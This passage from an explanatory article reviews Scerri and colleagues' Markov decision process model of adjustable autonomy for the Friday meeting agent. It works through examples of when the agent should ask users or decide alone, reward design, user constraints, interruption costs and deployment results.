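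With the illustrative utilities from the earlier discussion of LookOut, asking is best for probabilities between one third and about 0.78. If waiting for the answer lowers expected utility by 0.1, that range shrinks to between 0.44 and 0.67. With a reduction of 0.2, the range disappears, and the program should always either go ahead or do nothing. A delay can therefore remove the reason to ask even when the program is as unsure as it can be about what the user wants.

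Scerri and colleagues overstate when they say that LookOut did not address the possibility of a missing or late reply. Its time-out amounts to H(T)A, where the fallback decision is to do nothing. LookOut also waited longer if it heard the user say "hmmm" or "uh". This would make sense under the strategy model, because a user who is audibly thinking is more likely to answer soon.

### Robots that people neglect

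The other reanalysis concerned robots. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) wanted one person to manage several robots, so each robot would have to work unattended while the operator dealt with another. They plotted how well a robot works against how long its operator has neglected it. A robot steered by joystick works best with full attention but fails almost immediately without it. A fully autonomous robot does less useful work but keeps working when neglected. Robots that follow a list of waypoints, and robots that explore by themselves but favour regions the operator has marked, fall between these two.

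Scerri and colleagues translated each design into a strategy:

| Robot design | Strategy | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick | H | The robot can do nothing without the operator |
| Waypoints | H, with lower decision quality and a gentler wait cost | The operator's guidance is less detailed, but the robot needs it less often |
| Marked regions | HDH | The robot can choose its own waypoints, which relaxes its need for the operator |
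| Full autonomy | A | The robot decides everything, less well |

Scerri and colleagues then plotted the value of each strategy as the operator became less likely to respond. The curves had the same general shape as Goodrich's, and the researchers presented this match as a case of theory predicting experimental results.

Goodrich and colleagues had run only preliminary trials of their joystick system, and their curves were sketches of what they expected. They were still planning the first proper experiment, in which people would steer a robot around the top floor of a building while counting down from 3,653 by sevens. The agreement was therefore between two sets of expectations. Scerri and colleagues also had some freedom in the translation, because they chose a lower quality and a gentler wait cost for waypoints to match what was already known about waypoints.

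In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) later measured how well robots perform when left alone. They had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. Each student had to leave a robot for a set time while guiding another one or doing arithmetic. The researchers measured the neglected robot's progress toward its goal as a share of the fastest possible progress. After 30 seconds, a robot with a series of waypoints was still progressing at about 40% of the maximum rate. Robots that were steered by joystick or given instructions for only the next junction had fallen to zero or close to it.

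The curves crossed when eight people controlled a real robot in a condemned building and played Tetris between turns at the controls. The robot performed better at its peak when it took one instruction at a time than when it followed waypoints, but its performance fell sooner. Crandall and colleagues attributed part of the difference from the simulation to the real robot's inaccurate estimates of its position, which put some waypoints in the wrong place.

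These results support the general shape of the curves, in which more independent robots are less sensitive to neglect but sometimes have lower peak performance. They do not test the strategy model's main claim, because the robots did not choose when to hand over control or take it back, and the experimenters decided how long the human would be away.

### When one handover is enough

In the model, the best strategy is often a single step. An agent should decide alone if its judgment is nearly as good as the human's or if a reply would probably come too late. In the large meeting with an absent user, for example, HA is worth no more than A. The agent should ask once and keep waiting if delay does little harm. It should also do so if delay does harm at a steady rate, as long as the expected loss is smaller than the gain from a better decision and silence does not make a reply less likely. Asking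 once is also enough when the human is certain to answer promptly, as the manager at the screen did in TRAINS-95.

Office meetings rarely met these conditions for long, because the best strategy changed when the user walked out of the building. Scerri and colleagues concluded that Friday had to be able to change its plan whenever the situation changed, rather than follow a fixed strategy.

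## How is the choice written as a Markov decision process?

An MDP's policy gives an action for every state, and the state can include the user's location, so the agent can change its plan as the situation changes. Scerri and colleagues first restated the strategy model as an abstract MDP that could apply to any decision, then added what the team expects and what the agent can observe.

### The abstract model

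A state in the abstract model has three parts:

- who has control of the decision
- that person's or agent's response, if there is one
- the time, which runs in steps t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on up to the deadline

The agent can hand control to any member of E, including itself. It can also wait, or make a coordination change, D. Waiting leaves control where it is. If the human has control, the request stays open. If the agent has control, it puts off both asking the user and deciding, which can be sensible when a meeting is still hours away and the user can't yet tell whether they will be on time. The process ends when somebody responds or the deadline arrives.

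The transition probabilities below use q, the chance that whoever has control responds during the next time step, given that they have not already responded.

| Action at time t_k | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control to somebody else | They have control and have responded; time t_(k+1) | q |
| | They have control and have not responded; time t_(k+1) | 1 − q |
| Wait | The same party has control and has responded; time t_(k+1) | q |
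| | The same party has control and has not responded; time t_(k+1) | 1 − q |
| D | The same party has control and has not responded; time t_k − v | 1 |

A coordination change happens instantly, so nobody can respond during it. As in the strategy model, it moves the clock back by v.

If S(t) is the chance that no reply has come by time t, then q is [S(t_k) − S(t_(k+1))] / S(t_k). Scerri and colleagues print only the numerator, which is the chance, as seen from the start, that the reply will come in that step. If a user takes five minutes to reply on average, at a constant rate, the chance of a reply is 63% in every five-minute step for as long as the user stays silent. Without the division, it would drop to 23% in the second step, and the agent would give up too early.

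The state needs to include how long ago the agent asked if a reply becomes less likely the longer the agent waits, but not if the reply rate is constant, because q is then the same in every step.

The rewards come from the strategy model:

- Each step that passes without a decision earns −[W(t_(k+1)) − W(t_k)], the wait cost of that step.
- Each coordination change earns −c, its fixed cost.
- A response earns Q, the quality of a decision by whoever made it.

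Scerri and colleagues leave out the minus signs on the first two rewards in their table, but their text describes both as costs to the agent. The step costs add up to the total wait cost so far. After a postponement, the agent again incurs the lower costs of the earlier period, as in the strategy equations.

For this reason, Scerri and colleagues say that the best policy corresponds exactly to an optimal strategy. However, the strategy equations include the value of a reply that arrives after the deadline, while the MDP has ended by then. Waiting forever therefore scores slightly worse in the MDP, but this doesn't affect an agent that takes control back before the deadline.

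### Four time slots

An example with invented numbers shows how to solve such a model. An assistant has four time slots, numbered 0 to 3. In slots 0, 1 and 2, it can ask the user or leave an earlier request open, which has the same effect here. Waiting reduces the team's reward by 1 in slot 0, 2 in slot 1 and 9 in slot 2, when the other attendees are already in the meeting room. In each of these slots, the user has a one in two chance of replying, and a reply is worth 10. The assistant can decide alone in any slot, for a value of 4, and must do so in slot 3.

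| Slot | Value of asking | Value of deciding alone | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Not possible | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −9 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = −2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | −2 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | −1 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 6.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

The calculation runs backwards from slot 3 to slot 0. The best policy is to ask in slots 0 and 1 and then, if the user still has not replied, decide alone in slot 2. An assistant that gave up after one slot would get 6, and one that kept asking until slot 3 would get 5.

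The minus signs matter. If the sign of the wait cost were reversed, asking in slot 2 of the example would be worth 9 + 5 + 2 = 16, and the assistant would favor waiting most when waiting did the most harm.

### Adding a delay

The assistant can now postpone the meeting once, but only in slot 2. Postponing carries a penalty of 0.5 and returns the clock to slot 1. The state has to record whether the assistant has already postponed, because that determines whether it can postpone in slot 2.

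Once the delay has been used, the values are the same as before. If it is still available in slot 2, delaying is worth −0.5 + 5 = 4.5, more than the 4 from deciding alone. Slot 1 is then worth −2 + 5 + ½ × 4.5 = 5.25, and slot 0 is worth −1 + 5 + ½ × 5.25 = 6.625. The plan, written HDHA in the strategy notation, is to ask, ask again, delay, ask once more and then decide, stopping as soon as the user replies.

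The delay adds only 0.125 to the value of the plan, because it improves slot 2 by 0.5 and the assistant has a one in four chance of reaching that slot without an answer.

If the assistant can postpone as often as it likes, with a penalty of 0.5 each time, working backwards no longer gives the answer directly, because the values of slots 1 and 2 now depend on each other. Value iteration can still find it. If the first guess for slot 1 is 5, its value without any delays, the first round gives 4.5 for slot 2 and 5.25 for slot 1. The next two rounds give 5.375 and 5.4375 for slot 1, and the values converge to 5.5 for slot 1 and 5 for slot 2. Slot 0 is then worth 6.75.

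The best policy is now to delay whenever the assistant reaches slot 2 without a reply. This usually does little harm, since the average number of delays per meeting is only one half, and about one meeting in 2,000 would have ten or more. But if the user's phone is off and the assistant still assumes an even chance of a reply in each slot, it will keep postponing the meeting forever.

A rising penalty prevents endless delays, but an MDP can apply one only if the state includes the number of delays so far. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for the first delay, 0.9 for the second and 1.3 for the third. Returning to slot 1 with no further delays to come is worth 5, and deciding alone is worth 4, so a last delay is worthwhile only if its penalty is less than 1. The assistant will therefore delay at most twice, and the value of slot 0 is about 6.64.

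The three-part abstract state doesn't include the number of times a meeting has been delayed. Scerri and colleagues added this count to their model of meetings and made the penalty for a fourth delay infinite, so Friday could never postpone the same meeting more than three times.

### What the team expects

The abstract model treats the quality of each decision as a known number. In practice an agent has to work out how good its own decision would be from what it knows about the task. Scerri and colleagues therefore added features for the common case in which the agent represents a user who has a role in a team:

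- **The original expectation** is what the team first expected of the role, such as "meet at 3:00".
- **The current expectation** is what the team expects now. After a delay it might be "meet at 3:15".
- **The agent's own estimate** is what the agent thinks will really happen. If it doubts that its user will make even the later time, the estimate might be "meet at 3:30".
- **The status of the activity** covers how the joint task is going. There is also room for any other facts about the task that the decision affects.

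The gap between the first two features shows how far the agent has already moved the plan. Without the original time, a meeting delayed from 3:00 to 3:30 would look the same as one always due at 3:30. The gap between the current expectation and the agent's estimate shows how badly the team may be misinformed. In this example, colleagues will arrive at 3:15 and wait 15 minutes unless the agent updates them.

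Only a coordination change alters the current expectation, and it does so with certainty, because the agent announces the new time to the team. The original expectation never changes. The agent's estimate changes as new evidence comes in, and the designer has to supply the probabilities of these changes for each kind of task. The next section explains how the reward uses these gaps.

Scerri and colleagues used the same features for two very different decisions.

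| Feature | Will the user attend the meeting? | Is it time to close the auction for a speaker? |
|---|---|---|
| Original expectation | The time first scheduled | A good speaker, chosen early enough to prepare |
| Current expectation | The time left until the meeting, as now scheduled | The same, because the agent cannot delay |
| Agent's own estimate | Not stored; the user's location stands in for it | Whether a good bid has arrived or will arrive in time |
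| Status of the activity | The status of the meeting | The quality of the best bid and its lead over the second best |

In the meeting model, the state records time relative to the meeting, so a delay increases the time remaining. At 2:55, the state for a 3:00 meeting is "five minutes to go". If Friday then postpones the meeting by 15 minutes, the state becomes "20 minutes to go". The state also includes the original meeting time and the number of delays, which distinguish this meeting from one that has not been postponed.

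### Location instead of intention

Friday could not observe when its user would arrive, so Scerri and colleagues used the user's location to estimate it. A user who is outside the department just before a meeting will probably be late or absent. The model includes the probability that the user moves from one place to another in a given period, such as from the office to the meeting room, and these probabilities are used to calculate how late the user is likely to be.

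Location is also useful because users replied much sooner at a workstation than on a handheld computer. It therefore affects both how good Friday's guess would be and whether it is worth asking the user.

A user's location is only a rough guide to their availability. A user who has just left the office for the meeting and another who left an hour ago to go home may both be "away from the department", and a Markov model then gives them the same chance of turning up. A designer could separate them by adding the previous location or the time since the last move, but each addition multiplies the number of states. Location data cannot show whether a user at a desk is ready to answer a question. A later section covers models that treat readiness as hidden.

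The meeting model also assumes that a user who replies is right. If the user asks for a 15-minute delay, the model assumes the user will arrive on time for the new meeting. People often misjudge when they will arrive, but the assumption makes the value of a reply easy to calculate.

### How one policy contains many strategies

A small change to the four-slot example, without delays, shows what location adds. In this version, a user at their desk has a 50% chance of replying in each slot, but a user who is away has a 10% chance. After each slot without a reply, a user at their desk has a 20% chance of leaving, and anybody who leaves stays away.

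If the user is away in slot 0, asking is worth −1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the assistant should decide alone for 4. If the user is at their desk, asking is worth −1 + ½ × 10 + ½ × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4) = 6.4. The resulting policy is short:

| Slot | User at desk | User away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ask | Decide alone |
| 1 | Ask | Decide alone |
| 2 | Decide alone | Decide alone |
| 3 | Decide alone | Decide alone |

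The assistant may follow any of three strategies under this one policy. If the user is away from the start, it decides immediately. If the user is at their desk, it asks, then takes control back after one slot if the user leaves, or after two if the user stays but doesn't answer. The assistant looks up the action for its current state, so it doesn't have to pick a strategy in advance or make a new plan when the user leaves.

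Scerri and colleagues likewise describe a policy as a combination of many strategies, and the user's status determines which one the agent follows. In one policy for a class of meetings, Friday begins by asking the user. Depending on the user's response and location, it may next reach a state in which it waits, and then one in which it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes on its own. In that case Friday has followed the strategy HD, but if the user had replied promptly, the strategy would have been just H.

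The full meeting model also produced sequences that would be hard to guess. For a small meeting whose user stayed in the office, Friday's policy led to DDHDA, in which Friday postponed twice before asking. For a user who stayed away from the department it led to DDHA, and for one already in the meeting room it led to HA. Scerri and colleagues explain the early delays as buying time and reducing uncertainty. This makes sense when the state includes location, because a user who can't be found at 2:55 may be in the building by 3:10.

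There are too many policies to search one at a time. One version of the meeting model had 2,760 states with an average of about 3.3 actions available in each, which allows up to about 10¹⁴²⁷ policies. Value iteration avoids this search by finding the best action separately for each state, given the current values of the states that can follow it. One round of updates covers only about 9,100 state-action pairs.

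### The cost of finer time steps

The model had about 2,800 states for each meeting, which Scerri and colleagues attribute to their very fine division of time. Every extra moment at which Friday can act adds one state for each combination of the other features. For example, with invented numbers, 60 one-minute steps, four possible counts of past delays, three locations and a record of whether the agent has asked would make 60 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 states. Half-minute steps would double this to 2,880.

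To test how the model scaled, Scerri and colleagues made three larger versions, with 3,320, 3,880 and 4,400 states, in which Friday could act more often. The number of states grows in proportion to the number of time steps, but the amount of computation can grow faster. If a program updates every state in each round, information about the deadline moves back one time step per round. Halving the length of a step then doubles both the number of states and the number of rounds, so the program does about four times as much work.

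Shortening the time steps soon stops helping. In the earlier example, the user takes 20 minutes to reply on average, and the wait cost after t minutes is e^(0.1t) − 1. The user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's 4, and the ideal time for the agent to take control back is after 11.0 minutes. The results below assume the agent can take control back only at the end of a time step.

| Length of a step | Steps in an hour | Best time to take control back | Value |
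|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 | Decide at once | 4.00 |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 20 minutes | 4.36 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 15 minutes | 4.93 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 10 minutes | 5.06 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 11 minutes | 5.07 |

With 30-minute steps, the agent loses the whole benefit of asking because it must wait the full half hour, which is too long. Five-minute steps recover nearly all of that benefit. One-minute steps need five times as many states as five-minute steps and add only 0.01.

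The right step length depends on how fast the situation changes. In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) studied fire engines in a simulated disaster, where fires could spread out of control within nine seconds. They argued that coarse steps could miss a critical opportunity, while very fine steps created so many states that the model took too long to solve, so they used a model with continuous time. They also said that discrete-time methods, including the 2002 model, could handle only a few time steps. This understates what the 2002 office model could do, since it had thousands of states and divided time finely. But an office assistant can work out its policy long before a meeting, while a fire crew may have to do so as the fire spreads.

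The model can also become too large if it covers several decisions together. Friday's MDP covered one meeting at a time, but Scerri and colleagues acknowledged that an agent will generally face many decisions at once. Asking a user about several meetings makes the user less likely to answer promptly about any of them, and delaying one meeting may make it overlap with the next. A single MDP that tracked every combination of states for two meetings would need up to 2,800 × 2,800 states, or nearly eight million.

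## What should the reward count?

An agent that follows an MDP's policy does whatever earns the highest expected reward, so it ignores any cost that the designer leaves out. Scerri and colleagues expanded the abstract model's three rewards, for waiting, coordination changes and the final decision, into a function with six terms. With one human to ask, the reward for action a in state s at time t is

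R(s, a) = Q_H(t) × reply − λ₁f₁(|original − current|) − λ₂₁f₂₁(t) − λ₂₂f₂₂(|current − estimate|) + λ₃f₃(status) − λ₄f₄(a).

Here "reply" is 1 if the human has made the decision and 0 if not. "Original" is the team's original expectation, "current" is its current expectation, and "estimate" is the agent's own estimate. The designer chooses the functions, f, to suit the task, and the weights, λ, to set how much each one matters.

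| Term | What it measures | Failure it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Q_H | The value of the human's decision, if it comes | Deciding alone when the user knows better |
| f₁ | How far the plan has moved from the original | Delaying one meeting almost 50 times |
| f₂₁ | Time without news | Leaving colleagues waiting for a user who never replies |
| f₂₂ | The gap between what the team expects and what the agent expects | Telling colleagues that an absent user is about to arrive |
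| f₃ | The success of the joint activity | Wrongly cancelling the director's meeting or the weekly research meeting |
| f₄ | The cost of making a request | Asking the user about everything |

The terms also limit one another. An agent penalized only for silence could avoid the penalty by announcing a guess, so it also loses reward when the team's expectations differ from its own estimate. But an agent penalized only for this mismatch would change the plan whenever its estimate moved, much as Friday did with the 50 delays. The first penalty, f₁, therefore reduces the reward for each change to the plan.

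Scerri and colleagues print a plus sign in front of the last term, but it should be a minus. They describe f₄ as a cost, and a plus would reward the agent for interrupting people.

The quality of the agent's own decision follows from f₂₂ and f₃, so it has no term of its own. For example, the agent values a 15-minute delay by averaging the rewards over the possible outcomes, such as the user arriving at the new time or turning up at the old time after all, weighted by their probabilities.

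### The reward for a meeting

For meetings, f₁ depends on how many times the meeting has moved, because ten five-minute delays annoy people more than one 50-minute delay, even though both move the meeting by the same amount. The penalty also depends on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and the time left until the original start, and it is infinite for a fourth delay.

Scerri and colleagues merged f₂₁ and f₂₂ into one penalty for how late the user arrives, because silence and misinformation both leave colleagues waiting. This simplifies the model but loses some of what f₂₁ was meant to capture. If the user arrives on time, Friday receives no penalty, even if a colleague spent the previous half hour trying to find out whether the meeting would go ahead.

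The success term, f₃, has three possible values. If the user attends, the team gets the meeting's basic value plus whatever the user adds. If the meeting goes ahead without the user, the team gets only the basic value, and if there is no meeting, it gets nothing. A wrong cancellation therefore lowers the reward more when the meeting is more important. Finally, f₄ penalizes a message to a mobile phone more than a dialog box on a workstation.

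Suppose, with invented numbers, that a meeting is worth 4 without the user and 12 with the user. It is three o'clock and the user is missing. Friday estimates that the user is equally likely to arrive in five minutes or not come at all. Cancelling is worth 0, and starting without the user is worth 4. Postponing by 15 minutes is worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 4 = 8, minus the penalty for the delay. Asking whether the user is coming subtracts 1 from the reward, but Friday then has to postpone only if the answer is yes.

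### Changing the weights

The policy depends only on the relative sizes of the reward terms, so doubling all of them leaves it unchanged. To see how much the relative sizes mattered, Scerri and colleagues varied one weight at a time and solved the meeting model again for each value. They then counted the states in which Friday would ask the user, delay the meeting, say the user was coming, or say the user was not coming.

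As the penalty for changing the plan rose, Friday delayed in fewer states and said that the user was not coming in more states. The number of states in which it asked grew at first, then shrank. The same happened to asking when the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting rose. Scerri and colleagues believed that nobody had reported this effect before.

The three o'clock example shows how this happens. In the first three rows below, the user answers immediately, and the penalty for a postponement rises from row to row. In the last three, Friday cannot postpone, and the penalty for each five minutes of waiting rises. In these rows, the user takes five minutes to answer, and the others wait 15 minutes before starting if Friday wrongly says the user is coming.

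| Cost that varies | Act as if the user is coming | Ask | Start without the user | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing costs 1 | 7 | 6.5 | 4 | Postpone |
| Postponing costs 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Ask |
| Postponing costs 7 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | Start without the user |
| Waiting costs 0.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 4 | Tell the others to wait |
| Waiting costs 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Ask |
| Waiting costs 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Start without the user |

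Friday needs to check with the user only when postponing would do a moderate amount of harm, because then the right choice depends on whether the user is coming. In other cases it can be confident of its decision without checking. If postponing does little harm, Friday can postpone, since even an unnecessary delay matters little. If postponing does a lot of harm, Friday can decide against it, since a delay would hardly be worthwhile even if the user were on the way.

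When waiting does little harm, mistakes do little harm too, so here too Friday can act alone with confidence. When waiting does a lot of harm, Friday also acts alone, but without that confidence. In the last row of the table, an immediate answer would still be worth having, because it would raise the value of asking from 3 to 5. Friday decides alone only because waiting five minutes for the answer would do the team too much harm.

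Higher penalties for keeping people waiting also led Friday to delay the meeting in more states, but only in those where it had already delayed twice. The penalty for a third delay was normally too large, so Friday chose one only when keeping people waiting in the meeting room was worse.

The policy was much less stable when Scerri and colleagues varied the value of the meeting without the user. They explain that this changes the value of Friday's main actions and the quality of its decisions. For example, saying that the user is coming is worth much more if the meeting has little value without the user. This explanation makes most sense if the meeting's total value is fixed, so that a higher value without the user means that the user adds less. But in the printed reward function, the meeting's basic value is the same whether or not the user attends, so raising it should affect only choices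 that risk having no meeting at all.

The weights used in the office were 2 for the penalty for changing the plan, 1 for the penalty for waiting and 0.25 for the value of the meeting without the user. Small changes to any one of these made little difference to the policy. That is reassuring, because the designers had set the weights by hand and had no exact way to convert an unwanted delay into minutes of colleagues' time. However, the policy changed sharply at some other values, and Scerri and colleagues warn that policies for other kinds of work may be sensitive to small changes. They also varied only one weight at a time, so the tests don't show what happens if several are wrong together.

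The number of states in which Friday asks is also a poor measure of how often it interrupts people, because some states come up every day and others almost never. Changing a weight could add a hundred rare states without leading to any extra questions, or add one common state and double the interruptions.

### Slow replies and wrong answers

In another test, Scerri and colleagues varied the average reply time and the penalty for making a request. Friday asked in more states when the penalty was low and replies were quick. If the penalty was low enough, Friday sometimes asked even when the expected wait was long. If replies were slow enough, it never asked.

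For each request cost, the number of states in which Friday asked dropped sharply around a particular reply time and changed little on either side of it. Scerri and colleagues explain that the user's decision was often better than Friday's by a similar amount from state to state. As replies slow down, the expected cost of waiting therefore overtakes the benefit of asking at about the same point in many states. An error in the estimated reply time does little harm far from this point, but close to it even a small error can change Friday's behaviour in many states.

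The reward is also based on the assumption that users' answers are always right, which makes asking look better than it is. In the earlier example with four time slots, a reply is worth 10, and the assistant should wait two slots for one before deciding alone. If users sometimes misjudge when they will arrive, and a reply is worth only 7 on average, waiting in the second slot is worth −2 + ½ × 7 + ½ × 4 = 3.5. That is less than the 4 from deciding alone, so the assistant should stop waiting after one slot.

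### Rules that users can add

Users often know things that the designer doesn't, such as that they always answer when they are in their office. Few of them could express this as a reward function, so Scerri and colleagues gave them a tool for writing constraints instead. There are four types:

- **A forbidden state** is one that the agent must have no chance of reaching. Some users forbade any state with a meeting at noon, so Friday could not move meetings into their lunch break.
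- **A forbidden action** is one that the agent must never take in a given state. A user who is always reachable in the office can forbid everything except asking there at the time of a meeting.
- **A required state** is one that the agent must be certain to reach eventually.
- **A required action** is one that the agent must be certain to take eventually, in a given state.

Constraints can also affect earlier decisions. If users' rules forbid every action in a state, the state itself becomes forbidden, and so does any action that might lead to it. This may leave an earlier state with no permitted action, so the prohibition can spread backwards through the model.

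For each state, the planning program stores whether the agent risks breaking a prohibition from there, which requirements it is sure to meet, and the usual expected reward. When it compares actions, it first avoids breaking prohibitions, then meets as many requirements as possible, and uses the reward only to choose between actions that are equal on both. If a prohibition conflicts with a requirement, the prohibition takes priority, although the designer can reverse this order. The program can also detect such conflicts and report them to the user.

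A rule can have the opposite of its intended effect. In the four-slot example, suppose the user wants to keep the decision and so forbids the assistant to decide alone in slots 2 and 3. Deciding alone is the only action possible in slot 3, so slot 3 becomes forbidden. Asking in slot 2 might lead to slot 3, so slot 2 becomes forbidden too. The assistant then can't ask in slot 1 and has to decide alone there, one slot earlier than without the rule. The user has less time to answer, and the value of the plan falls from 6.5 to 6.

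This happens because a prohibition allows no risk, so a one in a million chance of reaching a forbidden state rules out an action just as a certainty would. Scerri and colleagues proved that their method respects the constraints whenever that is possible, but the proof relies on the model's probabilities. If the model wrongly assigns an event zero probability, the constraints don't protect against it.

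Scerri and colleagues tested how constraints affect planning by combining those of all their users, ten different constraints in total. Together these removed 1,180 of the model's 2,760 states and reduced the average number of actions available in the remaining states from about 3.3 to 2.5. Planning time fell by 28%, and by 53% in an enlarged version of the model with 4,400 states. These figures include the time needed to work the constraints back through the model.

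The constraints still left up to about 10⁶²² possible policies, so they could not replace the reward function. No single user was able or willing to write all ten constraints. Constraints work for a few firm preferences, such as a free lunch hour, but the reward function has to determine everything else.

### The cost of bothering somebody

Annoyance is the least developed part of the 2002 reward. The penalty for a request depends on how Friday sends it, but not on how many requests the user has already had that day or what the user is doing. Because Friday plans for each meeting separately, a user with six meetings could receive six questions in an hour, with no added penalty for the repeated interruptions.

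Michael Cheng and Robin Cohen proposed a fuller treatment in 2005. *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users* (Jung, 2010) describes their model, which extends the strategies of Scerri and colleagues in two ways. The model sets a penalty for bothering each person, and it lets an agent ask for information without giving up the decision. Cheng called the second addition a partial transfer of control, which Scerri and colleagues had left for future work.

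In one example, a speaker, Ed, has to cancel a presentation, and an agent must find a new time. It asks Bob, who leads the group, whether the meeting should be as early as possible or at the most convenient time for Ed. If Bob wants it early, the agent can pick the time itself. If Bob puts Ed's convenience first, Ed is the better judge, so the agent hands him the whole decision and takes it back if he doesn't reply by a set time. If Bob doesn't know or doesn't answer, the agent decides alone. The plan is a tree instead of a single sequence because the agent's next step depends on whether people reply and what they say.

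Such a question is valuable because the answer may change the agent's decision. Jung describes a fire crew that can take a direct route over a bridge, which an earthquake may have destroyed, or a longer route that avoids it. Suppose, with invented times, that the direct route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is standing and 40 if it is not, and the longer route takes 20. If there is a 60% chance that the bridge is standing, the direct route takes 22 minutes on average, so the crew should take the longer one. If somebody could tell them whether the bridge is standing, the average would fall to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 minutes, a saving of 6. If there is only a 50% chance of a reply, the expected saving is 3 minutes. The agent should ask only if this saving outweighs the delay and bother of asking.

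In Cheng's model, the cost of bothering somebody has two parts. The cost of the new request on its own is

base cost × attention × unwillingness.

The base cost is 5, 10 or 20 for an easy, medium or hard request. The attention factor is 0.75 for a relaxed person, 1 for a neutral one and 1.25 for a busy one, and the unwillingness factor ranges from 0.5 to 2.

The other part reflects earlier requests. The agent multiplies the base cost of each one by 0.9 for every unit of time since the request, so that older interruptions count less, and sums the results. It raises this total to the power of 0.75 for a willing person, 1 for a neutral one and 1.25 for an unwilling one, then adds it to the cost of the new request.

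The table shows what a medium request costs with these values. The last column assumes two earlier medium requests, five and ten time units ago.

| Person | No earlier requests | Two earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| Willing and relaxed | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| Neutral | 10 | 19.4 |
| Unwilling and busy | 25 | 41.4 |

An agent with these penalties has a reason to save its questions for the decisions that need them most, and to ask a less expert person who has had no recent requests. In the 2002 reward, only the fixed penalty that the designer sets for each type of request discourages repeated questions.

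An MDP with this kind of cost needs a record of past requests in its state. A single number is enough, because the agent can multiply the running total by 0.9 at each time step and add the base cost of any new request. But even with the total rounded to ten levels, the meeting model would grow from about 2,800 states to 28,000. Cheng's method avoids this by generating possible strategies and comparing their expected values, but the number of strategies also grows quickly as they get longer.

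Jung adapted the model to hospital emergency rooms, where staff have to find a specialist for a patient. If a system considers only expertise, it will keep calling the same few experts, who then become a bottleneck. Jung's model also treats unwilling people as more bothered by requests and less likely to reply. The model recalculates its plan with up-to-date information when an expert refuses or repeated requests go unanswered. *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, by Cohen, Jung and colleagues, combines these ideas in one framework for teams of agents.

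Jung presents Cheng's numbers as suggestions rather than measurements. The designer also has to decide how many units of bother equal one unit of decision quality, which is as much a judgment as choosing the weights in the 2002 reward.

Other researchers tried to estimate interruption costs from people's own reports. *BusyBody* (2004) describes a system that occasionally asks users during a training period how interruptible they feel. It then learns to predict the cost of interrupting each user from the time of day, their recent computer activity, their meetings and location, and whether they seem to be in a conversation. This replaces a designer's guess with evidence about each person, but collecting that evidence requires interrupting them. Their answers also reflect how they feel about being interrupted, which may differ from how much their work suffers.

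Timing matters too, because people generally recover more easily from an interruption that comes at a natural break in their work. In the 2002 reward, f₄ depends only on the action, so Friday gains nothing by holding a question until its user has finished a conversation. If f₄ also depended on the state, a designer could use predictions like *BusyBody*'s to set it. Friday could then weigh the disruption of interrupting now against the harm to the team from waiting a few more minutes.

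## Did the MDP agents work in daily use?

The research group used Friday heavily from June to December 2000. Scerri and colleagues report ten users in all, with five to ten Fridays usually running around the clock and an occasional temporary one for a visitor. They say several people began using Friday daily only after the MDP replaced the decision trees. The number of users fell sharply after December because people graduated or moved away, but a few kept their agents.

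Chalupsky and colleagues describe one policy in which, five minutes before a meeting, Friday asks a missing user what to do. If the user still hasn't arrived five minutes after the start time, Friday postpones the meeting.

### How much the agents did

The two accounts of the deployment give quite different figures.

| | Scerri and colleagues | Chalupsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings monitored | Nearly 700 | 1,128 |
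| Meetings delayed or rescheduled | About half, for most users | 285 (25%) |
| Share of these changes made by agents | Usually half or more | 230 of 285 (81%) |
| Speaker auctions settled by agents | 5 of 7 | 6 of 8 |

The extra auction took place on 21 November, and Scerri and colleagues leave it out. Neither paper explains why one meeting total is over 400 higher than the other, and the details Scerri and colleagues give about their figures don't account for the gap. They count a meeting once however often it moved, and they include regular meetings that were cancelled because somebody was travelling. Their figures are also per user, with some users having fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250.

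In both accounts, the agents made many of the changes and people made the rest. Scerri and colleagues take the agents' share as a sign that Friday was useful, and the users' share as a sign that autonomy needs to be adjustable. But almost any split would have supported both conclusions, and the counts don't show whether the delays Friday made alone were good decisions.

Agents chose the speaker by auction unless something unusual came up, such as a first-time visitor giving the talk. Not everybody had to bid, and one auction closed after four bids although nine people could take part. In another, the winner was willing to speak, but the program that matched people to tasks rated that person as not capable of it. Users could watch the bidding on screen and intervene, which was a useful safeguard because individually reasonable choices could have given the same person the job week after week.

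Scerri and colleagues date these auctions to 2001 in one table and 2000 in another. The year must be 2000, since the auctions took place during the seven-month deployment. Scerri and colleagues also list two auctions on 3 August, but Chalupsky and colleagues date the second to 31 August.

### Did Friday follow the predicted strategies?

Scerri and colleagues used their strategy equations to predict what Friday should do, then compared the predictions with what the MDP did. The equations assume that the user stays in one place, so they compared only cases in which the user did. Three of the six cases show the pattern.

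| Meeting | Where the user was | Best strategy in the equations | Strategy the MDP followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user active | Office | HDA, narrowly ahead of HA | DDHDA |
| Small, user active | Away from the department | HA | DDHA |
| Large, user passive | Away from the department | A and HA, tied | DDHA |

If we ignore the initial postponements, the MDP's strategy matches the best one from the equations, or one of the two best, in every case. Scerri and colleagues mention a slight discrepancy in the first case, but their table doesn't show one. The general predictions also held. Friday used different strategies in different situations, never waited indefinitely after handing over control, and generally ended by making the decision itself.

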